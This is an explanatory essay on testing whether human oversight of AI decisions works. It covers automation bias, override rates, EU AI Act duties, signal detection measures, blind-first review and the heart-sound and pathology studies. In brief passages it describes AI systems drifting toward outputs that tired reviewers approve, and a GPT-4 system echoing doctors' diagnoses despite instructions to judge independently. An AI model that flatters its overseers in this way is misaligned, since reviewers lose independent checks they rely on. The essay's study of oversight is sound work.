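# Tests of whether human oversight of AI still works

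## What human oversight is for, and why its records do not show that it works

Human oversight of an AI system means watching what the system does and stepping in when it goes wrong. For example, a radiologist signs off a scan that software has already marked, or a caseworker approves a benefit decision that a program has proposed. A programmer lets an AI agent (a system that carries out a task in many steps by itself) edit files, but must approve its riskier commands before they run. Regulators ask for such a person, and companies point to one when customers ask about safety. Having that person in place does not show that they would notice a wrong answer. There are ways to test this, and most are older than present AI systems. Hospitals, forensic laboratories, airports and law firms have long tested their human checkers.

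*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity with two parts, monitoring and intervening. Monitoring means comparing the system's behaviour and output with a benchmark, such as a performance threshold, a legal standard or a professional norm. Intervening means acting on what the monitoring finds, for example by correcting an output, halting the process, referring the case to someone senior or having the system retrained. Under this framework, oversight aims to reduce risk and is effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe. By that standard, a person who reads every screen carefully but makes none of the changes needed is not overseeing the system effectively.

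Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels of ambition for human oversight. The lowest is for the person to take over when the system fails or reaches its limits. The next is for the person to detect errors and override them. The highest is for the person and system together to do better than either would alone, which requires the person to catch bad outputs without overriding good ones. Error detection can fail at several points. The person may never receive the relevant information, may miss it, or may misread it. They may also understand it but have no power to act.

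### An invented benefits office

Suppose a benefits office uses an AI system to handle 10,000 claims a month. The system closes 9,000 of them as settled, and nobody looks at this closed pile again. The other 1,000 go to reviewers, who must check the system's output. Each of these claims comes with a recommendation (pay, refuse, or recover an overpayment) and a short summary of the file. The recommendation is wrong for 50 of the 1,000.

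The figure of 50 is an assumption. A real office would not know how many such claims there were, or which ones, and this causes most of the problems described below. Nobody has counted the mistakes among the closed claims either.

A reviewer who approved all 1,000 claims without reading them would be right 950 times. That makes it easy to stop reading, and at least three different things can go wrong in this situation.

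The best known is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output instead of checking the evidence. Suppose the summary gives a claimant's savings as above the limit and recommends refusal, but the bank statement in the file puts them below it. The reviewer approves the refusal without opening the statement. Professional skill offers little protection. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions beside them. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, whatever their level of experience.

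Anchoring can influence even a reviewer who opens the file. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes it as people agreeing more readily with a system's decision when they see it before forming their own. Suppose the system recommends recording an overpayment of €2,400. The reviewer works through the payslips, settles every doubtful item in the direction of that figure, and reaches €2,300. If she had started from the payslips alone, she would have reached €900.

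Framing is the system's choice of what the question is, which facts matter and which options exist. Suppose the system finds a mismatch between declared earnings and tax records, and offers the reviewer two options: recover the money at once, or in instalments. The file also holds a letter from the employer admitting that it reported the same wages twice, so there was no overpayment. A conscientious reviewer can check the sums, weigh the claimant's circumstances and choose instalments out of kindness, without ever asking whether the claimant owes anything. The EDPS treats this effect as part of automation bias, noting that a recommendation already includes earlier decisions about which data are relevant. It seems worth treating separately, though, because checking the recommendation more carefully does not correct it.

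### What the office's records contain

The office logs approvals and records the share of recommendations that reviewers override, the time they spend on each case, and the reasons they give. A manager who wants to know whether oversight works will probably start with these records.

The approval log establishes that someone with the right login pressed a button at a certain time. Careful reviewers press the same button.

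The override rate alone cannot show whether review works, because it does not distinguish right overrides from wrong ones. A perfect reviewer would override only the 50 wrong recommendations, a rate of 5 per cent. A reviewer who overrode the recommendation on every twentieth claim, without reading any of the claims, would have the same rate. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. The EDPS says this may be a sign of trust in the tool, and may be a sign that officers were not exercising their own judgment. It is right to be cautious, because in the invented office perfect review would also produce 95 per cent agreement.

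An override rate can also be low for reasons unrelated to attention. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three groups, and its advisers were allowed to change the result. According to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. The override rate in those offices would have reflected this pressure from managers.

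Time per case is similarly ambiguous. A reviewer who spends six minutes on a claim might read for all six, or read for one and spend the rest on a phone call. Thirty seconds might mean neglect, or an experienced reviewer handling a simple claim. Written reasons are no better, because reviewers can take them from the summary. A reviewer would write "income above threshold, refusal correct" whether they had spent an hour with the file or read only the summary's first line.

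Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking how such figures change. Attention may be waning if review times drop while approvals hold steady, if times do not rise when cases get harder, or if reviewers disagree with the system less often. These checks are sensible and easy to set up, but disagreement also declines when the supplier improves the system, and review times drop as reviewers learn the job. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such measures are a form of workplace surveillance and fall under Goodhart's law (a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure). Reviewers who know that the office is timing them can leave a file open while they do something else.

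Records can reveal that oversight is plainly missing, but they cannot establish that it works. Nobody can read a forty-page file in three seconds, so a month of approvals made that quickly should be enough to show that the reviewers are not reading the files.

Auditors have long asked separately about a control's design, its implementation and its operating effectiveness, and a legal commentary on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles, applies this distinction to AI. In the benefits office, the design is the written rule that a trained reviewer with access to the file must approve each recommendation before it takes effect. Implementation is whether the office built what the rule describes: whether the reviewers are trained, the file opens from the approval screen, and the software holds the payment until someone decides. Operating effectiveness is whether the arrangement stopped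 wrong recommendations over some period, which an office may not know even if it passes on the first two.

The same commentary adds that an approval record may show that someone approved without showing what information they had or whether they evaluated the case independently. It also notes that every control needs a trigger, an event that starts it. In the office, the trigger is the system's decision to refer a claim. The system refers none of the 9,000 claims in the closed pile, so even the best reviewers would never examine them.

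### What EU law asks for

The European Union's AI Act is the most prominent law to require human oversight, and it divides the duty between the provider, who builds the system, and the deployer, who uses it. In the European Commission's consolidated text, *Article 14* requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider must deliver each system in a form that lets the people assigned to oversee it understand its capacities and limits, remain aware of automation bias (the Act's term), interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. For certain biometric identification systems, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control.

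The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires deployers to monitor the system's operation, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Neither article requires a test of the reviewers. In the auditors' terms, both concern design and implementation. A deployer could train its staff, give them authority and archive every log without knowing how many wrong recommendations they catch. Awareness of automation bias is especially hard to pin down as a requirement, since a person can know about the bias and still show it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, find the awareness duty hard to enforce and argue that the Act, by focusing on providers, neglects two causes of the bias, the system's design and the context in which people use it. *How to Test for Compliance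 with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that clear standards for "effective" oversight are still missing, so an inspector would first have to decide what to measure.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them, as the law firm White & Case reports in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment, migration and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to systems inside products that already fall under EU safety law, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The benefits office would belong to the first group, but it might have until 2 August 2030, which a timeline from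 the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL gives as the final deadline for certain high-risk systems that public authorities use.

In its September 2025 paper, the EDPS went further than the Act, though only as advice, and it stated explicitly that it was not offering a legal interpretation. It recommends regular external audits that examine the people as well as the software, including how far reviewers depend on the system's output and whether they should record their own judgment before they see it. Where there are too many decisions to check them all, it suggests that people review a representative sample, but it acknowledges that this check comes after the decisions have taken effect and that errors outside the sample may go unnoticed. It also proposes "awareness checkpoints", which are short tasks or simulated anomalies placed in reviewers' normal workflow to show whether they are still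 paying attention. It ends by calling for standard metrics of how well oversight performs, which it describes as an urgent need.

### Whether the reviewer still helps

Mitchell and colleagues think the problem is worse than reviewers being useless. Their thesis is that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising an automated system wears down the attention and skill that supervision needs. The argument goes back to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when it fails. AI agents add approval fatigue, in which people facing repeated permission requests stop paying attention to what they are permitting.

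They also describe a feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate systems on signals from users, including approval. If the supplier of the benefits system counted approvals as successes, each wrong recommendation that a tired reviewer approved would enter the training data as a good one. The system would then drift towards whatever tired reviewers accept, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim.

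The paper is a position paper that relies on other people's research. The general finding that people monitor reliable automation badly is old and well supported. For AI agents, Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on developers' accounts of their own boredom and on early brain-activity measurements of people writing essays with a language model, a task quite different from a caseworker's review of a file. They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, and answer that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions for the user to authorise. That distinction is fair, but it doesn't show how fast a given reviewer declines or whether breaks and rotation would be enough to prevent it.

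Passi and Singh (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that evaluates AI agents. In their account, people can intervene only if they know what the system can and cannot do, can see what it is doing, and have real control over it. A pause button is of little use to someone who cannot tell when to press it. Without these conditions, they argue, the person becomes a "moral crumple zone" who absorbs the blame for failures that others shaped. Reliability makes oversight harder, since people have good reason to relax when a system is nearly always right.

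Yet Passi and Singh also hold that agents will always need human oversight, because failure is an ordinary part of how agents work. Mitchell and colleagues want to keep the reviewer but improve the conditions for the job. The case for keeping even a mediocre reviewer has three parts. First, a reviewer has the authority to refuse, stop the process or pass the case upwards. Second, a reviewer can be held accountable. The Mondaq commentary, though sceptical about paperwork, accepts that documents create authority and assign responsibility, and a claimant with a named official to complain to is better placed than one without. Third, a reviewer can correct errors. If reviewers catch only 15 of the 50 wrong recommendations, 15 claimants a month get the right decision who otherwise would not, which is a net gain if the reviewers wrongly change fewer than 15 of the 950 right ones.

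Each part of oversight can exist in name only. When England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020, its external advisory group had no power to alter the algorithm. In Robodebt, the Australian scheme that raised welfare debts automatically from 2016 to 2019, staff were formally responsible for validating debt notices, but many processed them without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume. Correction can also fail. The EDPS describes experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from a system built to reduce bias, and others from a system without that safeguard. The professionals showed no tendency to follow the fair recommendations over the unfair ones. An approval log would not have revealed this, but the researchers could see it because they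 knew beforehand which system was which and had another group decide without recommendations.

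## What a test of oversight measures

A tester of oversight has to know in advance which recommendations are wrong, as the Joint Research Centre's researchers did, and then count separately what reviewers do with the wrong ones and with the right ones. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) predicts that compliance checks will range from simple checklists to empirical tests of whether oversight works in a particular setting. The empirical tests require expertise in running studies with users, according to the paper, but the basic arithmetic is easy.

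### Two teams with the same override rate

Suppose two teams in the benefits office each review the same 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. Both teams override 50 recommendations, but Team A overrides 45 of the wrong ones and Team B only 5.

| | System alone | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct overrides (of 50 wrong recommendations) | 0 | 45 | 5 |
| Wrong overrides (of 950 right recommendations) | 0 | 5 | 45 |
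| Override rate | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| Claims decided correctly | 950 | 990 | 910 |
| Final accuracy | 95% | 99% | 91% |

The approval log would look the same for both teams, but team A removes four-fifths of the system's errors, while team B nearly doubles them. The office would end up with fewer errors if it approved everything unread than if team B reviewed it.

The table assumes that a reviewer who overrides a wrong recommendation replaces it with the right decision. This is always true when there are only two possible answers, but a reviewer deciding a sum of money can rightly reject an overpayment of €2,400 and then enter another wrong figure. A test should therefore score the final decision as well as the override.

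One proposed fix is to compare the override rate with the system's measured error rate. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper about generative models that write and test software, lists this comparison among its indicators of effective review and argues that someone who never overrides a fallible machine is not reviewing it. The comparison would expose a team that approves everything, but not team B, whose override rate matches the system's error rate exactly. The same list includes the share of deliberately inserted faults that reviewers catch, which would distinguish the two teams.

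### Sensitivity and the threshold for objecting

Signal detection theory is a standard way to analyse decisions that people make on imperfect evidence, such as whether a scan shows a tumour. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee AI. The paper separates a reviewer's sensitivity, which is how well she can detect errors, from her response bias, which is how readily she reports an error given the evidence she perceives.

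The calculation starts from two proportions. The hit rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer overrides, which is 90 per cent for team A and 10 per cent for team B. The false alarm rate is the share of right recommendations that she overrides, about 0.5 per cent for team A and 4.7 per cent for team B. Sensitivity, written d′, is then

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. A proportion of 50 per cent gives 0, 90 per cent gives 1.28, and 10 per cent gives −1.28. For team A, d′ is 1.28 − (−2.56), or about 3.8. For team B it is −1.28 − (−1.67), or about 0.4. A reviewer who objected to right and wrong recommendations equally often would have a d′ of 0.

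Team B's members object to wrong recommendations about twice as often as to right ones, so they do somewhat better than guessing. But right recommendations outnumber wrong ones by nineteen to one, so even with a low false alarm rate, the team's objections cause errors in more claims than they correct.

In a simple picture of d′, every file arouses some suspicion in the reviewer, and wrong recommendations arouse more on average than right ones. The distance between the two averages is d′. The reviewer objects when her suspicion passes a threshold, and she can move that threshold without getting any better at telling good recommendations from bad. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study in which language models do the overseeing, points out that an overseer's accuracy can change because either d′ or the threshold has changed, and that an accuracy score alone doesn't show which one changed.

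Suppose a reviewer with a d′ of 2 checks 1,000 recommendations, 50 of which are wrong. With a cautious threshold, she catches 25 of the wrong ones and overrides about 22 of the right ones, for an accuracy of 95.3 per cent. Her manager then complains about missed errors, and she starts objecting on weaker suspicion. Her d′ is still 2, but she now catches 42 wrong recommendations and overrides 151 right ones, and accuracy drops to 84 per cent. A test that counted only the errors she caught would show a large improvement.

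The reviewer prevents 17 more errors but makes 129 more wrong overrides, which reduces total harm if a missed error does more than about seven and a half times as much harm as a wrong override. That seems possible in an office where an override only sends the claim to a second official, but much less likely if an override stops someone's rent money. Signal detection theory doesn't settle where the threshold should be, but it shows that the manager has moved the threshold without improving the reviewer's ability to spot errors.

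The formula assumes that the two spreads of suspicion are bell curves of equal width. Because z is infinite at 0 and 100 per cent, a tester also has to adjust the counts slightly when a team catches everything or nothing. A single d′ pools every kind of error, so a team that is excellent at spotting wrong sums but misses wrong framing could still get a respectable score if the test contained mostly wrong sums. Langer and colleagues extend the theory to unfair outputs, but the tester must first choose a standard of fairness, because without one no objection can be counted as a hit or a false alarm.

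### Better than the system, or no worse than the person

The EDPS calls oversight effective when human involvement has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes", which leaves open what to compare the outcomes with. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) offer two criteria in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. Oversight may count as successful if the person and the system together do better than the system alone, or if together they do no worse than the person would do unaided. These comparisons show whether the reviewer and the system, respectively, are worth having.

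A team can meet either criterion and fail the other. Suppose the office's staff decide 88 per cent of claims correctly without the system. Team B, at 91 per cent, then does better than unaided staff but worse than the system's 95 per cent. Now suppose the supplier is unprepared for a change in benefit law, and the system is right on only 700 claims in 1,000. Reviewers correct 120 of its 300 errors and change 20 of its right answers to wrong ones, which leaves 800 correct decisions. They have beaten the system by ten percentage points, and their 140 overrides look like active oversight in the log, but they have done eight points worse than they would have without the system.

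Schlicker and colleagues had 48 physicians and final-year medical students classify heart sounds with the help of an AI system. When the system was right 90 per cent of the time, participants using it scored 81.45 per cent, less than the system alone. With less reliable versions, they scored higher than the system but fell below unaided performance.

The criteria are alternatives, so an office should choose one before it sees its results. Otherwise it could often find one that it passed. The right choice probably depends on what the office would do without the oversight arrangement. The reviewers need to beat the system if the office would otherwise let it decide alone, while the reviewers and system together need to match unaided staff if the office would otherwise go back to ordinary casework. Neither comparison accounts for how serious the errors are, so a team could pass on average accuracy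 while missing the few mistakes that ruin someone.

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels of ambition, the highest of which requires the human-AI pair to beat both the person and the system working alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) calls this synergy and looks for it in 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95 per cent of the human-AI systems analysed, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, which is close to a reviewer's position. The paper expresses each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. Pairs did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone (g = −0.23).

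When people outperformed the AI, the pair did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI outperformed people, the pair did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One research team used the same experimental design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. On spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI, so they would have done better to accept every answer the AI gave. On classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves over the AI. If this hypothesis is right, it is a problem for oversight, because organisations tend to buy systems that outperform their staff.

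Those experiments mostly predate generative AI. The same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, repeated the analysis in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), which covers 420 papers on generative AI and 1,955 measured effects. Almost none of these studies were in the earlier set. On average, human-AI pairs again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (g = −0.35). AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the underlying numbers may be wrong. The average is also a poor forecast for any one office, because results varied widely between experiments and the experiments concern joint work in general rather than review in particular.

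Only 171 of the 1,955 effects came from experiments that also measured the AI working alone. The other experiments can show that a tool helps people, but not whether people improve on what the tool does alone. An office that wants to know whether its reviewers help also has to measure the system's accuracy without review.

### How to make the reference answers

Every figure so far depends on the reference answers, the answers that count as correct when someone scores the test. If senior staff produce them by going through the system's recommendations and marking the wrong ones, the reference answers may include some of the system's mistakes.

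*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, Association for Computational Linguistics, 2025) measured how large the effect can be. The researchers hired crowdworkers to label 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about health and vaccination, choosing from 20 themes such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some groups worked unaided. Others saw themes suggested by the language model GPT-4, either as text or already highlighted on the screen, and could ignore them.

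The majority's labels overlapped with GPT-4's by 40 per cent when people worked unaided and by 81 to 87 per cent when they saw its suggestions. Schroeder and colleagues then graded the same GPT-4 answers against both sets of human labels, using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels that it finds. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels people made with its suggestions.

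The annotators do not seem to have been careless. Those who saw suggestions spent at least as much time on each excerpt as those who did not, failed simple comprehension checks no more often, and in most groups reported more confidence in their work. But their conclusions still changed. "Basing decisions on data" was the rarest motive for vaccination in the unaided labels, with 4 instances, but it appeared 19 times when annotators saw GPT-4's suggestions as text.

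The task was subjective and the annotators were not specialists, so suggestions might sway experts less when they judge a benefits claim against written rules. Some of the changes may have been improvements, since a suggestion can point out what a tired reader missed. The experiment can't separate improvement from deference, because it had no standard for the right labels other than the annotators' own judgments. A test of oversight can't rely on reference answers that may partly reflect deference to the system under review.

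Such a test can give very misleading results. Suppose the benefits office's senior staff can see the system's recommendations when they set the reference answers, and they accept 30 of the 50 wrong ones. The system then appears to be 98 per cent accurate. If team A's 45 correct overrides are spread evenly over the 50 errors, 27 of them now count as wrong. The team appears to have lowered accuracy from 98 to 96.6 per cent, when it actually raised it from 95 to 99 per cent.

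The people who set reference answers should therefore work from the raw file, without seeing the system's recommendation, its summary, or the reviewer's decision. The summary is withheld because it reflects the system's framing. If it leaves out the employer's letter about wages reported twice, an expert who reads only the summary will calculate an overpayment as confidently as the system did.

It also helps to have two experts judge each case separately and a third settle their disagreements. Agreement between the experts is reassuring but doesn't prove that they are right. Spurthi Tallam, a software engineer writing in the Hindustan Times, points out that five people with the same misunderstanding will agree perfectly. She gives the example of a public-service chatbot that explains correctly who qualifies for a scheme but omits the application deadline. One reviewer passes the answer because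 the rules are accurate, and another fails it because a citizen who followed it would apply too late. Before anyone starts marking, the office has to decide what a correct answer must contain. Where experts still disagree, it seems fairest to report the case separately, since a reviewer can hardly be blamed for missing an error when the experts can't agree that there is one.

Sometimes later events provide an answer without a panel, for example, when a tribunal rules on an appeal. But these rulings cover only contested claims, and people the office overpaid rarely complain.

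### Capacity, practice and coverage

Even with sound reference answers, a catch rate of 90 per cent can mean different things depending on whether the test measures capacity, practice or coverage. Capacity is whether reviewers can judge a case properly when they have the file, enough time and a reason to concentrate. Practice is whether they do so on an ordinary day with forty claims waiting. Coverage is whether the cases that need judgment reach them.

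Coverage, capacity and practice correspond roughly to the points at which Gaube and colleagues expect error detection to fail. Coverage fails when information never reaches the reviewer, capacity fails when the reviewer can't interpret it, and practice fails when the reviewer could interpret it but no longer looks.

The share of all errors that reviewers catch is the share that reaches them multiplied by the share of those they notice. Suppose reviewers catch 45 of the 50 wrong recommendations in a quiet room where they know they are being tested, but only 30 of the 50 in normal work. Suppose the system also wrongly settles 1 per cent of the 9,000 claims it closes without review, adding 90 errors. The office then has 140 errors a month, and its reviewers catch 30 of them, or about 21 per cent. A report that quoted the 90 per cent from the quiet room would be accurate but badly misleading.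 Even perfect reviewers would catch only 50 of the 140 errors, because they never see the other 90.

Three kinds of test mainly measure capacity. In blind-first review, the reviewer records a judgment before seeing the system's recommendation. In reconstruction, she states the problem, the material facts and the options using only the raw file, which tests whether she could notice a wrong framing as well as a wrong answer. In withholding, staff decide a random share of cases without the system's output. This shows how well they decide unaided, a figure that Schlicker and colleagues' second criterion requires.

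Measuring what reviewers do in practice requires a test they cannot prepare for. In a freeze probe, the tester stops the work without warning, hides the screen and asks the reviewer what she knows about the current case. A planted error is a known mistake that the tester puts among real recommendations to see whether anyone catches it. If the office announces which batch contains the planted errors, reviewers will read that batch with unusual care, and the test will measure their capacity to catch errors rather than their usual practice.

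None of these tests measures coverage if it uses only the cases that reviewers already receive. To measure coverage, someone has to sample closed cases, or the individual cases that a summary covers, and look for ones that the system counts as settled although the issue is still open.

The distinction matters most when the office decides what to do about a poor result. If reviewers cannot judge a claim, the office needs to train or replace them. If they can judge it but don't, more training will probably help little, and a smaller caseload might help more. If the wrong claims never reach them, the office has to change the system's rule for referring cases.

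## Recording a judgment before the AI recommendation is shown

Blind-first review is the most direct way to find out whether a reviewer could catch a wrong recommendation, because she has to give her own answer before she sees the system's. The benefits office could run it like this:

1. The software opens the raw file of a claim and hides everything the system has added, including the summary, highlighted passages and any risk score.
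2. The reviewer enters a decision and rates her confidence in it, say from 1 (guessing) to 5 (certain).
3. The software locks both entries and records the time.
4. It shows the recommendation in the form that reviewers normally see.
5. The reviewer, who can go back to the file, enters a final decision and a new confidence rating.
6. A tester later compares the first decision, the recommendation and the final decision with the reference answer.

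The lock stops a reviewer from quietly changing her first answer once she sees that the system disagrees. The confidence rating helps the tester interpret changes of mind. Giving up a guess is often sensible, but a reviewer who gives up an answer she was certain of should be able to say why.

The system must not see the reviewer's answer either. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), some doctors pasted their own diagnoses into a chat with a GPT-4 system before it gave its opinion. The system was instructed to analyse the case independently. Even so, in a sample of 58 cases, all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48 per cent of the time when the doctor had gone first, but only 3 per cent of the time when the AI had gone first. An office that let its system read the first judgments would record a lot of agreement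 that meant very little, because the system's answers would not be independent of the reviewers'.

### Two tools that put the person first

Pathologists already make their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's result when they use Paige Prostate, software that looks for cancer in scanned slides of prostate tissue. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it in 2021. According to the FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Paige Prostate* (reproduced by the medical-software firm Innolitics), the software analyses each slide in the background while the pathologist examines the whole slide and decides on a diagnosis. The pathologist then activates the software, which marks the most suspicious spot if it finds one. A pathologist who has already found cancer need do nothing more, but one who decided "no cancer", or deferred the decision to get more information, is prompted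 to look again, starting at the mark.

The FDA's evidence came from a study in which 16 pathologists each read 527 slides, 171 of them with cancer, first without the software's result and then with it. They entered both classifications in an electronic form, the kind of record that blind-first review needs. On average, each pathologist missed the cancer on 18 of the 171 slides at the first reading, then changed about 13 of those to "cancer" or "defer" after seeing the software's result. On average, each wrongly cleared fewer than one slide that they had flagged before. The share of cancer slides that pathologists flagged rose from 89.5 to 96.8 per cent. On the benign slides, each pathologist dropped about ten false suspicions and added six, a difference that could be due to chance.

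The first readings also show differences between people that can't be seen in the final ones. One general pathologist flagged 73 per cent of the cancers alone and 97 per cent with the software, while one specialist flagged 93.6 per cent alone and 94.2 per cent with it. The generalist's final result was slightly better, but she would be a much worse safeguard if the software failed.

The published tables combine slides on which the software was right with slides on which it was wrong, so they cannot show how well pathologists resisted wrong advice. Some of the improvement may also come from looking at the slides twice. In routine use, the operating steps require the pathologist to decide before switching on the software, but not to record that decision in a locked entry. A pathologist in a hurry could therefore switch it on after forming only a vague impression.

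*DOCUEVAL* (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025) describes a tool that uses a language model to evaluate documents such as research papers and grant proposals. Reviewers must finish their own evaluation before the tool shows them the model's. It then displays the two side by side, highlights the differences, and gives the model's reasons for each criterion with the passages they are based on. Reviewers can flag wrong reasoning, and the tool logs their comments. The paper demonstrates the tool on one simulated paper review and reports no data on human reviewers, so it illustrates the design without showing that it works. Highlighting the differences probably also draws attention away from points on which the reviewer and the model agree but are both wrong.

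### Measuring changes of mind

Suppose the benefits office tests a reviewer on 100 past claims, and she must decide whether to pay or refuse each one. The tester has chosen the claims so that the system is wrong on 20 of them, because a random sample would contain only about five wrong recommendations, too few to show how she handles them.

| First judgment | Recommendation | Claims | Right final decisions |
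|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 68 | 68 |
| Wrong | Right | 12 | 9 |
| Right | Wrong | 15 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 83 |

Before seeing the AI's advice, she judged 83 of 100 claims correctly. The advice was right on 68 of those 83 claims and wrong on the other 15, and she kept her correct judgment on 6 of the 15 (40 per cent). She also corrected 9 of the 12 wrong first judgments (75 per cent) for which the advice was right.

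Her final accuracy is also 83 per cent, because after seeing the recommendations she corrects nine answers and changes nine others from right to wrong. She meets both of Schlicker and colleagues' criteria for successful oversight, since she beats the system's 80 per cent and does no worse than she does alone. Yet she catches only 6 of the 20 wrong recommendations, although she had answered 15 of those claims correctly before seeing the recommendations. She hardly distinguishes good advice from bad, since she follows 75 per cent of the right recommendations that contradict her first answer and 60 per cent of the wrong ones.

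With only fifteen cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval (the range of true values reasonably compatible with the result) around that figure of 40 per cent runs from about 20 to 64 per cent. The office would need to test her several times, or pool results from several reviewers, before drawing firm conclusions. It should also ask for a second decision on some claims without showing any recommendation, because people change a few answers just from looking again.

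For amounts of money, counting right and wrong answers throws away information. Psychologists who study how people use advice have a measure for this, the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

The weight of advice is 0 for a reviewer who ignores the advice, 1 for one who adopts it, and 0.5 for one who moves halfway toward it. Suppose a reviewer calculates an overpayment of €900, sees that the system recommends €2,400, and settles on €1,500. She has moved €600 of the €1,500 between her figure and the system's, so her weight of advice is 0.4. The change improved her answer if the claimant owed €1,500 but worsened it if the claimant owed €900, so the tester should average the weights separately for right and wrong advice. An average of 0.5 is also ambiguous, because every reviewer may be moving halfway, or half of them may be copying the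 system while the other half ignore it.

The formula is undefined when the first answer equals the advice, because it then divides by zero, and it can give extreme weights when the two are close. A reviewer who starts at €2,390 and moves to €2,350 after seeing advice of €2,400 gets a weight of −4, although she changed her answer by only €40. The tester should leave such cases out or report them separately.

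### The heart-sound experiment

Many people hope that blind-first review will improve decisions as well as measure them. A reviewer who has already worked through the evidence might use the recommendation to check her answer rather than to form it. Researchers call this kind of arrangement cognitive forcing because it makes people think before they get help.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three forcing designs, one of which made people decide before they saw the AI's advice, with designs that only showed the advice and an explanation. The forcing designs reduced overreliance on the AI, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022) found that veterinary radiologists reading X-rays were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, if they recorded a provisional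 answer first.

Schlicker and colleagues expected people who judged first to catch more of the AI's errors. They randomly assigned 48 participants to two groups of 24 and told all of them that the AI had scored 96 per cent in validation. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, in four blocks of ten. The AI-first group saw the recommendation before hearing the recording. The judge-first group heard the recording, classified it and rated their confidence, then saw the recommendation and could revise their answer.

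Without telling anyone, the researchers reduced the system's accuracy from 90 per cent in the first block to 60, 50 and finally 0 per cent. In the last block they also paired each sound with the image of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was badly wrong.

Participants' accuracy fell along with the system's, from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. In the last block, the judge-first group scored 52 per cent and the AI-first group 65 per cent, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Unaided accuracy, which they could measure only in the judge-first group, showed no significant decline. So this group could still classify the sounds about as well as before, but their final decisions were less accurate than their unaided judgments. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so this shortfall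 must come from people giving up right answers.

Afterwards, only three people in each group, 12.5 per cent of all participants, mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly, 37.5 per cent said they had noticed changes in the system.

The confidence ratings suggest an explanation. In the judge-first group, people became less confident in their first answers as the experiment went on, although those answers were no worse. Their confidence also fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96 per cent led participants to doubt themselves when they should have doubted the AI. Judging first may have made this worse by repeatedly confronting people with clear contradictions between their answers and the AI's.

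The gap between the groups in the last block is uncertain and amounts to little more than one recording in ten per person. The published averages and spreads imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −2 to 27 percentage points. The groups' scores changed differently over the four blocks (p = 0.037), but did not differ significantly overall (p = 0.716). This is reasonable evidence that judging first did not bring a large benefit, and weak evidence that it does harm.

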